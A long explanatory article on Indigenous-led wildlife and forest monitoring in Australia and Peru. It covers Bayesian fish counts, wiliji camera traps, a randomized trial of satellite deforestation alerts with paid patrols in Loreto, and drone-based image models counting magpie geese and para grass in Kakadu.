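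Guenzler (2025) reported in *Indigenous knowledge key to tracking bilbies* that the method works best for animals that leave visible tracks on soft ground. Cultural rules also limit who can search. Kealyn Kelly, a North Tanami ranger, told Land Rights News that some women or some men may not enter certain sites, so the rangers divide the group. A survey designed without the rangers could easily send someone to a randomly chosen plot that is off limits to them.

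### Turning fish counts into a probability of change

The Bardi Jawi people live on the Dampier Peninsula in north-western Australia and depend on fish, or *aarli*, for food. They worry that recreational fishing has increased, especially since the road to the area was sealed in 2019. In 2018 the Bardi Jawi Rangers invited the Australian Institute of Marine Science, a government research agency, to help them design a monitoring programme.

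*Incorporating uncertainty in Indigenous sea Country monitoring with Bayesian statistics* (Cure, Barneche and colleagues, 2024) reports the first five years of results. Rangers and elders chose ten kinds of fish as an indicator, including *barrambarr* (bluebone), *biindarral* (coral trout) and *maarrarn* (mangrove jack). The partners selected five reef sites in different clan areas, some easier to reach than others.

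Every August or September from 2018 to 2022, they lowered cameras to the seabed in front of bags holding a kilogram of crushed pilchards. This avoided sending divers into strong currents among sharks and crocodiles. They made five 30-minute recordings at each site, although they surveyed one site in only two of the years. To avoid counting a fish twice, analysts recorded the largest number of each of the ten species visible in any single frame, then added these numbers together. The 108 usable videos gave an average of 13.5 fish, with a credible interval of 3.0 to 23.6.

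Twenty or so videos a year are not many when counts vary this much. The researchers used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible values and uses the data to work out which are more probable. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The researchers set broad starting assumptions about the average number of fish and how much counts differ between camera positions, sites and years.
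2. The model compares many possible combinations of these values with the 108 counts, and gives more weight to combinations that would make the observed counts likely.
3. The computer draws 10,000 combinations according to their weight. Each draw contains a possible average for 2018, the baseline year, and for every later year.
4. For each draw, the researchers divide the later year's average by the 2018 average. A ratio below 1 means a decline.

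The probability of a decline is the share of draws with a ratio below 1. These three draws are invented to show how it works:

| 2018 average | 2019 average | Ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | 0.64 | Large decline |
| 12 | 11.5 | 0.96 | Small decline |
| 10 | 12 | 1.20 | Increase |

For 2019, about 7,500 of the 10,000 draws had a ratio below 1:

Probability of decline = 7,500 / 10,000 = 75%

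Given these videos and this model, there was a 75% probability that fish were less abundant in 2019 than in 2018. The probability of a decline from 2018 was 65% in 2020, 32% in 2021 and 65% in 2022. These probabilities don't show how large any decline was or what caused it.

The rangers' management plan has four health categories: poor, fair, good and very good. The probability of each category is the share of the model's draws that fall within it. "Very good" includes any increase and any decline of less than 10%, so the small decline in the table would count as very good. This is why "very good" could be the most probable category in 2019 despite a 75% chance of decline. It was the most probable category in all four years, with a probability between 40.4% and 82%.

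A conventional yes-or-no test checks whether the data would be surprising if nothing had changed. With so few videos, the result will often be "not statistically significant", which a committee could easily take to mean that nothing changed. A probability is more useful to rangers, who might, for example, watch a reef more closely at 65% but ask people to stop fishing there only at 90%. Cure and colleagues argue that managers can still choose a single category while seeing how likely the others are.

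Evidence that rangers themselves find this useful is limited. According to the scientists' notes, rangers and other community members were most comfortable with a line joining the yearly averages. The scientists later added pie charts in the management plan's traffic-light colours, and write that rangers are now "embracing uncertainty" in discussions. Cure and colleagues acknowledge that this account reflects the views of Western scientists, and plan to collect evidence directly from Traditional Owners. The rangers and other Traditional Owners have used the monitoring results to negotiate zoning in a new marine park, but the results had not yet led to any decision on harvest limits.

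The researchers also used 9,000 simulated datasets to test whether their design could detect a decline. On average, the model gave a probability of decline above 80% only after 50% to 70% of the fish had gone. A 30% loss produced a probability of about 60%. When the simulated population did not change, the model gave about 40% instead of the correct 50%. Even using four times as many cameras at the same sites made no clear difference.

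The 75% for 2019 is therefore weak evidence of a decline, and a figure near 50% is not reassuring. Cure and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for such a variable coast, and that the ten kinds of fish behave too differently to combine in one number. The overall figure also doesn't show differences between sites. Djulbard and Jigoorloon were mostly poor or fair, while abundance at Ngamagoon was increasing.

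The new system also uses a different baseline. The rangers previously described the fish in words against a 2011 baseline, with "poor" meaning that only a limited amount of fish was available. The new system compares every year with 2018. If 2018 was an unusually good year, later years will look worse than they were. If fish had already declined by then, the comparison won't show that decline. People who have fished these reefs for decades may be able to say which is more likely.

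### What the wiliji record can support

The Nyikina Mangala Rangers, who work south-east of the Dampier Peninsula, have monitored the wiliji, an endangered rock-wallaby, since 2012. It lives on a few rocky outcrops, all on land where the Nyikina Mangala people hold native title, a form of land rights under Australian law. Elders treat wiliji numbers as a sign of the health of the whole rocky landscape. *Monitoring the Endangered wiliji (Petrogale lateralis kimberleyensis) on Nyikina Mangala Country* (Lavery, Watson and colleagues, 2025) used the rangers' camera-trap photographs to answer three questions the rangers had asked: which animals the cameras detected most, how long to leave the cameras out, and how many wiliji lived at an outcrop called Malarabba.

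The first two questions had clear answers. The cameras detected wiliji 1,637 times, more than any other animal. They also recorded feral cats 62 times, dingoes 12 times and red foxes three times. The foxes were at the extreme edge of their known range, where conservation managers had not widely considered them a threat.

To decide how long to leave the cameras out, the researchers estimated the chance of detecting wiliji on a single night. If that chance is *p*, the chance of missing them on every one of *n* nights is:

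(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Malarabba, rangers needed 18 nights without a photograph to be 95% sure that no wiliji were present, which corresponds to a chance of about 15% per night of photographing wiliji if they were there. They needed 19 nights at the Edgar Range. At the Grant Range, where wiliji are sparse, the nightly chance was only about 6.5%, so rangers needed 45 nights. A three-week survey there could easily miss them.

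Estimating abundance was harder. The researchers could not tell individual wiliji apart, so they used the same type of model as in the elk study.

| Survey at Malarabba | Cameras | Detections per 100 camera nights | Estimated wiliji | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2018 | 35 | 30.9 | 75 | 38–182 |
| June–August 2021 | 38 | 56.3 | 160 | 84–273 |
| November 2023–February 2024 | 40 | 33.3 | 108 | 49–235 |

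The middle estimate is more than twice the first, but the intervals overlap so much that the change is uncertain. Nobody had measured how far wiliji range, so the researchers used figures for a smaller species of rock-wallaby that lives in a much wetter area. The detection rates rose and fell with the estimates, but both came from the same photographs, so the rates are not independent evidence for the estimates.

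The lower estimates followed wildfires that burned more than three-quarters of Malarabba in November 2017 and November 2023. Darraga John Watson, a Nyikina Mangala elder and co-author, calls wildfire "the most important threat to wiliji". The estimates fit this view, but three surveys are too few to prove it. The team also surveyed at different times of year, which could have affected how often wiliji passed the cameras. Some animals may also have left after the fires instead of dying.

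Because the rangers had kept the photographs, they could use old surveys to investigate new questions, but they needed outside help with the most demanding one. Walalakoo Aboriginal Corporation, which represents the Nyikina Mangala people, brought in scientists for the modelling under agreements that left intellectual property with the Traditional Owners. The rangers now plan to study the animals' home ranges, which should improve the model. They do not expect cameras to replace their judgement. Lavery and colleagues describe cameras as most useful in places that people rarely visit, and elsewhere as a support for assessments by people who know the rocky country well.

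### Whether science can settle the question

A scientific survey is a good standard for judging other methods only if it has been shown to be accurate. Researchers can check this in a few cases. DBCA, the Western Australian government's conservation department, tested its method for counting bilbies from scat DNA on a newly reintroduced population whose founders it already knew. None of the four studies had a check like this. The counts from the Karuk team's reports nearly matched those from the cameras but were far below the scat estimate, so how accurate they seemed would have depended on which survey the team compared them with.

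Other researchers object to the comparison itself. In *Creating Synergies between Citizen Science and Indigenous and Local Knowledge*, Tengö, Austin and colleagues (2021) describe Indigenous rangers in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, who test streams for salt, toxins and bacteria and also draw on local knowledge of how the water in each place should taste, smell and look. Tengö and colleagues write that to ask which kind of information is more accurate "is to miss the point", because each describes the water differently and both are useful for decisions. Critics object more broadly that such comparisons always use science as the standard.

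Their argument is convincing when the methods observe different things. People who remember how a waterhole tasted can notice a change that a test for bacteria would miss, but they cannot reliably taste bacteria. The argument is less convincing when both methods estimate the same quantity. The Karuk herd cannot have had both 0.56 and 1 elk per square kilometre in the same winter. The difference matters to anyone setting a hunting limit, so people need to find out why the estimates differ.

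At the bilby site near Lajamanu, for example, 80 cameras ran for a year without recording a single dingo. Geyle and colleagues knew dingoes were there because people had seen the animals and their tracks. They suspect the cameras missed the dingoes because every camera stood away from roads, which dingoes prefer to travel along.

Scientific maps can have similar gaps. The Biodiversity Council, an Australian group of experts, describes tracking surveys that found the great desert skink, a large burrowing lizard, further south-west in Martu Country than scientists had thought. Local people already knew it was there, just as elders at Magnetawan had known about the lynx.

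Disagreement can also expose weaknesses in local observations. A driver who reports many elk may know the best places to look, or may use the road more often than others. Connor and colleagues suggest that people reporting elk record when and where they were looking and how far away each group was. This would let the Karuk team separate a change in the herd from a change in people's travel, but it would add work for the drivers and the staff who take their reports.

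## Satellite deforestation alerts in the Peruvian Amazon

The surveys of elk, bilbies, fish and wiliji could not show whether monitoring helped the animals, because no comparable group went without it. A trial in Loreto, a region of north-eastern Peru, had such a group because a lottery assigned only 39 of 76 Indigenous communities to a programme of satellite alerts and paid forest patrols (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021, *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*). Rainforest Foundation US, a non-profit organisation, ran the programme with ORPIO, which represents Indigenous peoples of the eastern Peruvian Amazon. The best estimate is that the programme halved forest loss in its first year, but the data are also compatible with no effect.

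### From a satellite image to a patrol

Landsat satellites repeatedly photograph the same ground in visible and infrared light. Each pixel covers 30 by 30 metres, or 0.09 hectares. Leaves absorb red light and reflect much of the near-infrared, while bare soil reflects more red and less near-infrared, so a pixel's values change when someone cuts down the trees. Alert software discards cloudy pixels, compares the others with earlier images, and flags those that have changed enough to suggest tree loss.

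As with the detection threshold for a camera trap, setting the cut-off means balancing missed clearings against false alarms. Each system has its own rule. For example, a newer system described in Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW* flags a pixel that has lost more than 30% of its vegetation cover compared with the same period in the previous three years.

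The alerts in the trial came from Geobosques, the Peruvian government's platform, which used Landsat-based data from Global Forest Watch, an online monitoring service. Many communities had no internet or phone signal, so a courier brought each community the latest alerts, maps and coordinates on a thumb drive once a month, according to Ruiz, Bewick and colleagues in *Supplied with Tech, Indigenous Forest Monitors Curb Deforestation*. A clearing could be several weeks old by the time a patrol set out.

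Each community chose three monitors, who learned to use the alerts offline on a smartphone. They travelled to the flagged places, took photographs and recorded what they found. They earned $8 a day and had to patrol once a month to be paid. Their pay did not depend on how many clearings they reported or how much forest survived, so they had no financial reason to invent clearings or hide them.

The monitors filed 8,107 reports, with a median of 195 per community. The monthly number doubled over the first year, although the monitors did not patrol more often or travel further. Slough and colleagues think the monitors had learned where to look. The monitors may also have become more willing to report small clearings, and this part of the study had no control group to separate the two explanations.

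The community then decided what to do. Outsiders do most of the clearing in these forests, but community leaders told the researchers that individual members or families often make undisclosed deals with them. A community might therefore discipline its own members, confront the outsiders or ask the state to act. Ruiz and colleagues report that the people responsible for a clearing in Vista Hermosa abandoned it after residents showed them satellite images of it. Buen Jardín de Callarú, a Ticuna community under pressure from coca farmers, sent evidence of seven hectares of clearing to Peru's environmental prosecutor. Eos, a science news magazine, reports that the invaders left and the clearing stopped. *Smartphones and Satellite Imagery* (Bewick and Ruiz, 2019) describes the weeks of planning with the authorities before an attempted arrest there. These success stories do not show how often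 such responses worked.

### The trial and its estimates

The researchers and their partners began with 122 eligible communities along the Napo and Amazon rivers. Leaders of Indigenous federations narrowed these to 76 based on community interest, logistics and safety. The average community had 486 people and 6,493 hectares of land. The organisers grouped the communities by federation and by the threats they faced, then drew lots within each group in front of all the federation leaders to make the choice fair and visible.

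Three of the 39 communities assigned to the programme never joined it. One was heavily involved in logging and did not want to take part. The other two were so close to illegal activity that staff could not reach them safely. The researchers still counted all three in the programme group, because dropping them would have removed some of the most threatened places from only one side of the comparison. This approach, called intent-to-treat analysis, measures the effect of being offered the programme.

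The main outcome was the area of tree cover that satellites recorded as lost between March 2018 and February 2020. In simplified form, the model was:

Loss in a community = baseline + effect × assignment + adjustments + unexplained difference

The assignment variable is 1 for the 39 communities assigned to treatment and 0 for the 37 controls. The analysis adjusts for each community's earlier forest loss, its forest area and its group in the lottery.

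| Period | Estimated change per community | 95% confidence interval | Change relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | −8.4 ha | −19.4 to +2.6 ha | −52% |
| Second year | −3.3 ha | −13.6 to +7.0 ha | −21% |
| Both years | −11.7 ha | | −37% |

Ruiz and colleagues publicised reductions of 52% and 21%, as did WRI's *Global Forest Watch Helps Indigenous Peoples Reduce Deforestation*, from the World Resources Institute, which runs Global Forest Watch. Slough and colleagues give the 52% and the 37% in their main text, but not the 21%. It can be worked out from their other figures:

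1. If 8.4 hectares is 52% of the loss in control communities, they lost about 16.2 hectares each in the first year.
2. If 11.7 hectares is 37% of their loss over both years, they lost about 31.6 hectares in total.
3. That leaves about 15.4 hectares for the second year, and 3.3 is 21% of 15.4.

The publicised percentages therefore match the paper's central estimates, but they leave out the uncertainty. Converted in the same way, the first-year interval runs from about a 120% fall to a 16% rise, and the second-year interval from an 88% fall to a 45% rise. Forest loss can't fall by more than 100%, so the lower end of the first interval mainly shows how imprecise the estimate is.

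Before the trial, the researchers had decided to test only for a reduction, which makes a real one easier to detect. Even so, the first-year result had a p-value of 0.06, meaning that if the programme had no effect, chance alone would produce a reduction at least this large about 6% of the time. The second-year p-value was 0.26. The estimate for all communities was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in any month.

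### Where the effect appeared and what may have caused it

The researchers also split the communities into two halves by their earlier forest loss. They found no clear effect in the less threatened half, where there was little loss to prevent. In the more threatened half, the programme reduced first-year loss by an estimated 22 hectares per community, with an interval from a 46.3-hectare reduction to a 2.3-hectare increase. The difference between the halves was statistically significant. Most of the benefit seems to have come from preventing large clearings in the worst-affected tenth of communities, only about eight places.

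Rainforest Foundation US estimates that the monitoring costs about $6 per hectare of forest per year, according to WRI. For an average community in the trial, that would be roughly $39,000 a year, or about $4,600 for each hectare saved in the first year. The same money would probably save more forest in places under immediate threat.

Ruiz and colleagues go further and suggest that similar programmes could save 134,000 hectares in Peru over a decade. They quote Tom Bewick, then Rainforest Foundation US's director for Peru, who said, "Loreto represents everywhere." The trial does not support that claim, because federation leaders had chosen communities where the programme looked workable, and most of these communities had legal title to their land. Loreto also has few roads, so people who clear forest usually arrive by river, where a community can more easily notice or stop them.

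The trial can't show how much the satellites contributed either, because communities in the programme received alerts, training, phones and pay together, and no group received only alerts or only paid patrols. Slough and colleagues cite earlier research that found no evidence that alert systems alone had reduced deforestation in Latin America. Paying three people to patrol the forest each month might have achieved much of the effect without satellite alerts.

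The second year's estimate may have fallen by chance, since the two intervals overlap almost entirely. The state also ran a campaign against coca growing in one river basin that year. Slough and colleagues found signs that this reduced clearing in some of the worst-hit control communities, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Clearing could also have moved to land outside the communities in the programme. The researchers found no evidence of this in the surrounding areas, but their estimates for those areas were imprecise too.

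Forest loss was also a narrow measure of success. A satellite that detects cleared pixels can miss loggers who take a few valuable trees and leave the canopy mostly intact. The researchers measured forest loss with the same kind of data that the monitors received, so if outsiders responded to the patrols by clearing smaller patches, measured loss would have fallen by more than real loss. Errors in the satellite data matter less where they affected both groups equally.

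Similar trials elsewhere give more reason to think that community monitoring works. In *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, Purohit summarises coordinated experiments in 747 communities across Peru and five other countries. The combined results showed a modest reduction in the use or degradation of shared resources. Slough and colleagues report that this effect was smaller than the one in Peru but very unlikely to be due to chance. However, three of the six trials concerned water, and the technology ranged from phones to water-level sensors. The combined result therefore supports organised, paid monitoring in general but provides little evidence about deforestation alerts.

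### What happened to other patrols

The programme also changed whom residents saw as responsible for the forest. A year after it began, the researchers surveyed 742 households in 63 communities. In communities with the programme, 91% of residents could name at least one monitor. The share who regarded monitors as the authority responsible for the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than in the control group.

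Slough and colleagues had expected the programme to encourage collective action, but residents became less willing to pay for community patrols and relied less on assemblies and group patrols for information about the forest. General attendance at assemblies did not fall. The researchers suggest that the monitors had become something like local officials, doing a job that volunteers used to do unreliably.

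If that is right, a community could be worse off when the funding ends, with no paid monitors and weaker volunteer patrols. Wendy Pineda of Rainforest Foundation US told Eos that many communities had continued monitoring after the funding ended and the pandemic began. This is encouraging, but it is a partner's account, not a trial result. Eos also reported criticism that none of the paper's authors was from Peru, so the published interpretation of these changes came entirely from outsiders.

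### What a patrol adds to an alert

An alert can correctly detect tree loss but mislead people about its cause. Families in these communities can use small plots for houses and gardens. A new garden can look like an invader's field from above, but a patrol can tell them apart.

| What the patrol finds | Was there tree loss? | What the community might do |
|---|---|---|
| The trees are still standing | No | Record a false alarm |
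| A storm or landslide brought the trees down | Yes | Record the cause |
| A family made a garden under community rules | Yes | Nothing |
| A member secretly let loggers in | Yes | Discipline the member |
| Outsiders cleared the land | Yes | Confront them or call the authorities |

Only the first of these is a software error. The others depend on local knowledge and the community's rules. Ruiz and colleagues write that monitors gathered evidence for the community after verifying that a clearing was unauthorised. Neither they nor Slough and colleagues, in their main text, say how many alerts were false alarms or permitted gardens. Without those numbers, readers cannot calculate what share of alerts pointed to illegal clearing.

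A separate government programme gives some idea of how ground reports differ from satellite data. Peru's National Forest Conservation Program pays communities about $2.75 per hectare a year to protect their forests and requires four patrols a year. In *Alert-Driven Community-Based Forest Monitoring* (2022), Cappello, Pratihast and colleagues compared 445 of the programme's satellite alerts with observations from 45 communities. New plantations accounted for 76.4% of forest change in the satellite data. Patrols attributed 42.3% to plantations, left 26.8% undefined, and recorded causes such as wind, cattle and logging that the satellite categories did not include.

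Cappello and colleagues think the patrols were probably more accurate because their members knew the land. The comparison can't prove this, since the two sets of data mostly describe different places. About 95% of the field observations came from routine patrols, whose routes the communities chose, and about 5% from patrols sent to check an alert.

As with the gibbon recordings, checking the alerts cannot reveal what the system missed. Routine patrols can come across missed clearings, but they tend to use accessible routes, so both the patrols and the satellite can miss a remote clearing.

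Delays limited what communities could do with the government's alerts. Of the 23 field observations that the researchers could match to an alert, patrols made eight about 20 days after the alert, ten after about 60 days, and five after 110 to 125 days. After four months, a patrol can still identify a plantation but is unlikely to catch anyone felling trees. The government had sent these alerts as printed maps. Cappello and colleagues recommend phones and argue that communities should help design the forms and choose how securely to store and send their data.

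### The programme and the alerts in 2025 and 2026

The programme has grown well beyond the trial. Rainforest Foundation US's *2025 Annual Impact Report* counts 291 monitors in Peru, who patrolled about 1.05 million hectares that year, more than twice the area in 2024. These figures do not show how much forest the patrols saved, because the larger programme has no control group. In most regions, monitors still report to community assemblies, which choose the response.

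Indigenous organisations have also taken on more of the technical work. In September 2026, AIDESEP, Peru's national Indigenous organisation, published *Loreto*, which describes a new satellite information hub in San Mateo, part of the Matsés community. The hub will support more than 70 monitors and process alerts closer to where they work, rather than at ORPIO's centre in Iquitos. This could shorten the delays that Cappello and colleagues found.

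The state has begun to provide money as well. According to Rainforest Foundation US's *Winter 2025 Newsletter* (2025), the National Forest Conservation Program has accepted eight communities from the Napo area, which will receive a total of $1.4 million over several years for preventing deforestation. This could keep patrols going after grants end. It also creates an incentive that the trial avoided, because a monitor may feel pressure not to report a neighbour's clearing if the community's income depends on having no deforestation.

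The alerts are now faster and more detailed. Berger, Carter and colleagues (2026) describe a Global Forest Watch map layer that combines four alert systems, some of which use radar. Radar can penetrate the clouds that often hide the Amazon from Landsat. The combined alerts have a resolution of 10 metres, compared with 30 metres for Landsat.

Software now also estimates why the trees disappeared. Global Forest Watch's *See What's Driving Deforestation Alerts for the First Time* describes an algorithm that labels an alert's likely cause only when confidence is high, and can revise the label up to three times as new images arrive. Logging is easiest to recognise soon after the damage, while farming and mining may take longer to identify. These labels could help monitors decide which alerts to visit first. But "agriculture" could correctly describe both a family's garden and an invader's coca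 field, so the community would still have to determine whether whoever cleared the land had permission.

In July 2026 Global Forest Watch began changing its name to Global Nature Watch. Local organisations will test its new AI monitoring platform, Horizon, and give feedback, according to *The Next Generation of Grantees* (Global Forest Watch, 2026). Finding out whether Horizon helps communities protect more forest would take another trial, ideally one that gives some communities the new alerts and others only paid patrols.

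### The danger to monitors

Monitors on patrol may encounter people committing a crime. WRI's *Indigenous Communities Fend Off Invaders in the Peruvian Amazon* recounts how Teófilo Magipo, president of the community of Nuevo Saposoa, argued with an outsider over a clearing and showed him the satellite data. "The satellites are watching you," he warned. The data gave Magipo evidence, but it could not have protected him if the man had become violent.

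Reporting illegal logging can be dangerous. In 2014, four Ashéninka leaders from Saweto, in the Peruvian Amazon, were murdered after years of reporting it. Rainforest Foundation US, which supports their families, reports that an appeals court upheld the killers' prison sentences only in 2025. It also cites an estimate by the campaign group Global Witness that 146 land and environmental defenders were killed or disappeared worldwide in 2024. About a third of those killed were Indigenous.

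AIDESEP's *Defensores indígenas y amenazas territoriales en Loreto*, from August 2026, announces a study of threats to Indigenous defenders in Loreto. The study identifies illegal logging, mining, drug trafficking and armed groups among the dangers, and finds threats concentrated in areas including the Putumayo and Yavarí river basins.

Slough and colleagues' main results cover forests and community governance, but not threats or injuries to monitors. The comparison therefore leaves out an important harm, especially because the programme appeared to work best where the pressure on forests was greatest. The places that most need monitoring may be too dangerous for it, as with the two communities that staff could not safely reach.

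Global Forest Watch suggests that communities can reduce the risk to monitors by investigating clearings remotely with satellite data. Monitors can also use drones to inspect a clearing from a distance. Both provide less information than a visit, and neither can reliably show who gave permission for a clearing. A community could first ask its own members about an alert, then use recent images or a drone, and send people only if the assembly judges the visit safe. It may be best not to send a patrol for some alerts.

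Monitors also need the authorities to act on what they find. Ane Alencar of the Amazon Environmental Research Institute, who was not involved in the trial, warned in Eos that the effect could fade if offenders see no consequences. Global Forest Watch reports that community monitors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo documented 40 cases of illegal activity, only four of which led to prosecutions. When offenders are not prosecuted, monitors have taken the risk of identifying people who remain free to come back.

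## Drones, magpie geese and invasive grass in Kakadu National Park

In Kakadu National Park, in Australia's Northern Territory, Traditional Owners decided which places and species mattered before engineers trained any models, whereas monitors in Loreto worked with satellite alerts that other people had designed. The Kakadu project, Healthy Country AI, used drones and image models to count magpie geese and map para grass, an invasive weed, on the Nardab floodplain. Its partners reported that the number of geese rose from about 50 to more than 1,800 after rangers cleared some of the weed. Weed control is a better explanation for that rise than AI, but the partners reported no comparison with an untreated wetland.

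Aboriginal people in the north of the park are known as Bininj and those in the south, including the Jawoyn people, as Mungguy. They own the land and lease it to the Australian Government, and the two manage the park jointly. Bininj/Mungguy members hold 10 of the 15 seats on the park's board.

According to The Canberra Times, farmers brought in para grass in the 1960s, before the park existed, to feed cattle and buffalo, and it has since invaded about 3,500 hectares. Cranney (2019), writing for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, explains that magpie geese leave because the grass crowds out the wild rice, spike rush and two other water plants they eat, and because they need open space to build floating nests. The grass also causes damage that a goose count would miss. It can grow head-high, so people can't see crocodiles. In the National Environmental Science Program's *Keeping Country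 healthy in Kakadu National Park*, Simon Dempsey, a Traditional Owner and ranger, says it blocks his family's turtle-hunting grounds and stops him taking relatives to the floodplain to teach them how to care for it.

### Setting priorities first

Traditional Owners had asked for more oversight of research in Kakadu, which led in March 2018 to a steering committee with elders from all the clans in the park. *Using Bininj/Mungguy indicators to monitor the health of Country* (Robinson, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committee directed the project, choosing Nardab for work on weeds and Jarrangbarnmi (Koolpin Gorge) for work on fire. The committee also chose Anlarr, but a fire in 2019 made that site too dangerous to visit.

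The team spent most of the first year agreeing on who would make decisions, where to work and what to study. The committee asked the researchers to start with bush tucker, the foods people hunt and gather. In May 2019 it widened the focus to the health of Country as a whole and asked for more elders and young people to take part.

By then the technology was already in use. Steve van Bodegraven, a Microsoft engineer, said in an Australian Associated Press story in The Canberra Times that rangers could look back at how the wetland looked in December 2018. The important places and foods were therefore identified before the images were taken, but the full set of indicators developed alongside the drone work.

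Para grass covered too much of Nardab for rangers to treat it all. Bangalang, Nadji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Indigenous values and priorities for wetlands* how Bininj values guided the choice of sites. People considered whether a site could support turtles, file snakes, geese and fish, whether families used it to share knowledge, and what it offered tourists. The National Environmental Science Program (2021), which funded the research, reported that para grass was invading the areas Bininj considered the best habitat for turtles and geese. Bininj chose the sites without a model, and because they chose places they valued, the spraying also went to good wildlife habitat.

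### Five indicators, one of them about species

The steering committee and the Traditional Owners of the two sites settled on five indicators.

| Indicator | What it covers | How the team tracked it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Health and abundance of bush tucker species | Drone images and Traditional Owners' assessments |
| Culture and community | People's access and connection to Country | Voice recordings of Traditional Owners on Country |
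| Economic | Training and jobs in caring for Country | Who took part and what skills they gained |
| Sharing Indigenous knowledge | Elders and young people spending time on Country together | Number and type of trips |
| Sharing science and Indigenous knowledge | How well the research partnership worked | Ratings and comments from participants |

Only the first indicator concerns species, and the image models contributed only to that one. The other four resemble the social indicators that Thompson and colleagues found more often in Indigenous-run monitoring. A wetland with many geese would still do poorly on those four if families could not reach it or elders had nobody to teach.

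Some public accounts left out much of what the committee had asked for. Lee Hickin, then Microsoft Australia's national technology officer, told AAP that Traditional Owners had shown the company "what to measure, which is geese numbers". Geese were easy to count from the air and made a good news story.

One weakness of the social indicators is that several tracked activity the project itself paid for, such as jobs for co-researchers and trips to Country. More than 30 Bininj/Mungguy people worked on the project, which is a real benefit, but these indicators would probably fall when the grant ended, even if nothing had changed on the floodplain. To judge the long-term health of Country, the park would also need to track jobs and trips that research money doesn't fund.

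### From a drone flight to a dashboard

Microsoft's *AI transforms Kakadu management* and Cranney's article describe the technical system as it stood in 2019. It worked roughly like this:

1. A ranger flies a drone in a grid over the chosen area, about 60 metres above the wetland, and collects thousands of images.
2. The ranger uploads them to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.
3. People label images using both Indigenous and scientific knowledge. The labels identify geese and para grass, and distinguish grass that is growing, wet, burnt or dead.
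4. Custom Vision, a Microsoft service for training image models on a customer's own labelled pictures, learns from these examples. The models then look for geese and para grass in the remaining images.
5. The software converts the results into goose numbers and the extent of para grass, which rangers can view on a phone.

The labels for the condition of the grass matter because rangers need to know whether spraying worked. With a single label for para grass, a patch that had just died could look like a failed treatment. Microsoft credits Indigenous knowledge with guiding this work but does not explain who assigned the labels or how people settled disagreements.

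Speed was the main practical attraction. Justin Perry, a CSIRO scientist, told Cranney that rangers used to mark by hand where they had sprayed, in 40°C heat, and couldn't tell right away what had died or grown back. He wanted them to know within weeks whether a treatment had worked, so they could decide what to try next.

The team designed the dashboard in workshops with Traditional Owners and park rangers. It shows the drone results beside people's assessments and covers all five indicators. Users can look closely at one waterhole or compare the same place in different months. The team also matched the dashboard to the indicators in the park's performance plan, which should make it easier for managers to use the results in their normal reporting.

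When Microsoft announced the project, two Custom Vision models were running and ten more were planned. Two years later, Robinson and colleagues still listed only two measurements from the images in their final report: goose numbers and the spread of para grass.

A search found no accuracy figures in that report or in the accounts from CSIRO and Microsoft. Cranney writes that the software gives "a more accurate estimate of the bird population", but includes no precision or recall figures and no comparison with a human count. The article also doesn't explain how the team avoided counting a bird twice when it appeared in more than one image. Error rates from that time would help people judge the goose counts, but they would not predict how a new model would perform, because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019.

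### Ratings that lead to decisions

On each trip to a site, people rated every indicator from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (healthy). They discussed the ratings as a group and agreed on actions for the researchers or park rangers.

This differs from the usual way of linking monitoring to action. Conservation managers often choose one ecological measurement and a threshold in advance. An invented rule might be:

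Spray if para grass covers more than 30% of the wetland

Such a rule is clear, but it prompts no action until conditions get bad, and it doesn't account for whether people can use the place. The Kakadu ratings had no such fixed threshold. Robinson and colleagues found that healthy ratings (4 or 5) triggered a decision as often as unhealthy ones. They don't report how many ratings or decisions this finding is based on.

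Their example from Nardab shows how a good rating could lead to more work:

| Stage | What happened at Nardab |
|---|---|
| Problem | Para grass blocked hunting areas and crowded out goose habitat |
| Treatment | Rangers sprayed places that Traditional Owners had made a priority |
| Evidence | The team flew drones, and Traditional Owners assessed the floodplain on the ground |
| Rating | People rated both Country and knowledge sharing as healthy |
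| Decision | The group chose to continue its work on knowledge sharing |

The project's researchers reported that para grass cover had fallen to 17% by late 2019. Under the invented 30% rule, managers would have stopped at that point. The group instead considered knowledge sharing essential to the wetland's health, so they saw success as a reason to continue. Assessments at the project's sites often led to small steps, such as visiting together again, doing a small burn early in the dry season, or inviting young people to interview their elders.

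This makes sense if people's care is part of what keeps Country healthy. But if both high and low scores lead to action, the score is not a trigger in the ordinary sense. The group discussion may have produced the decisions, and people might have made the same ones without any scores. The team could test this by recording which actions followed which scores. If low scores usually led to repairs and high scores to maintenance, the scores would be useful in choosing what to do. But rangers have limited time, and a system in which every result calls for action gives them little help deciding what to drop.

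The evidence is clearer that feedback changed the research itself. Participants used the same five-point scale to rate how well the researchers were working with them. At the committee's suggestion, the non-Indigenous researchers left while people discussed the project, then came back to hear the results. After the first evaluation, the project hired a local Indigenous coordinator to organise consultations. After a session at Nardab, it committed to always paying Traditional Owners as senior authorities on monitoring trips.

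In 2021 the ratings and the AI were only loosely connected. The dashboard showed both, but Robinson and colleagues described building decision triggers into it as future work. People had to look at the results and decide whether to spray, because no goose count triggered spraying automatically.

### What people feared about the drones

Traditional Owners at both Nardab and Jarrangbarnmi worried about drones. Macdonald, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Indigenous-led responsible innovation*, describe how Jawoyn people and researchers agreed on rules for flying them at Jarrangbarnmi, in the south of the park. The area is part of what Jawoyn people call sickness Country, where a careless flight could cause much more serious harm than a loss of privacy. Powerful creation ancestors, including Bula and Bolung, the rainbow serpent, are present there, and disturbing them could be fatal to Jawoyn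 people and others. Some sacred sites are also restricted to men and others to women.

In June 2019, fourteen Jawoyn people and five non-Indigenous researchers camped there for two days with park staff. The researchers had decided beforehand to abandon any method that Traditional Owners did not endorse. A young participant followed the Traditional Owners' instructions to draw a map of where the team could and could not work. The researchers then showed how they could program the drone to fly only over an approved area.

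People had three main fears, and the agreement addressed each one.

| Fear | Response |
|---|---|
| A pilot might see a restricted sacred site, including one reserved for men or women | Traditional Owners choose the flight area and the positions of cameras and sound recorders |
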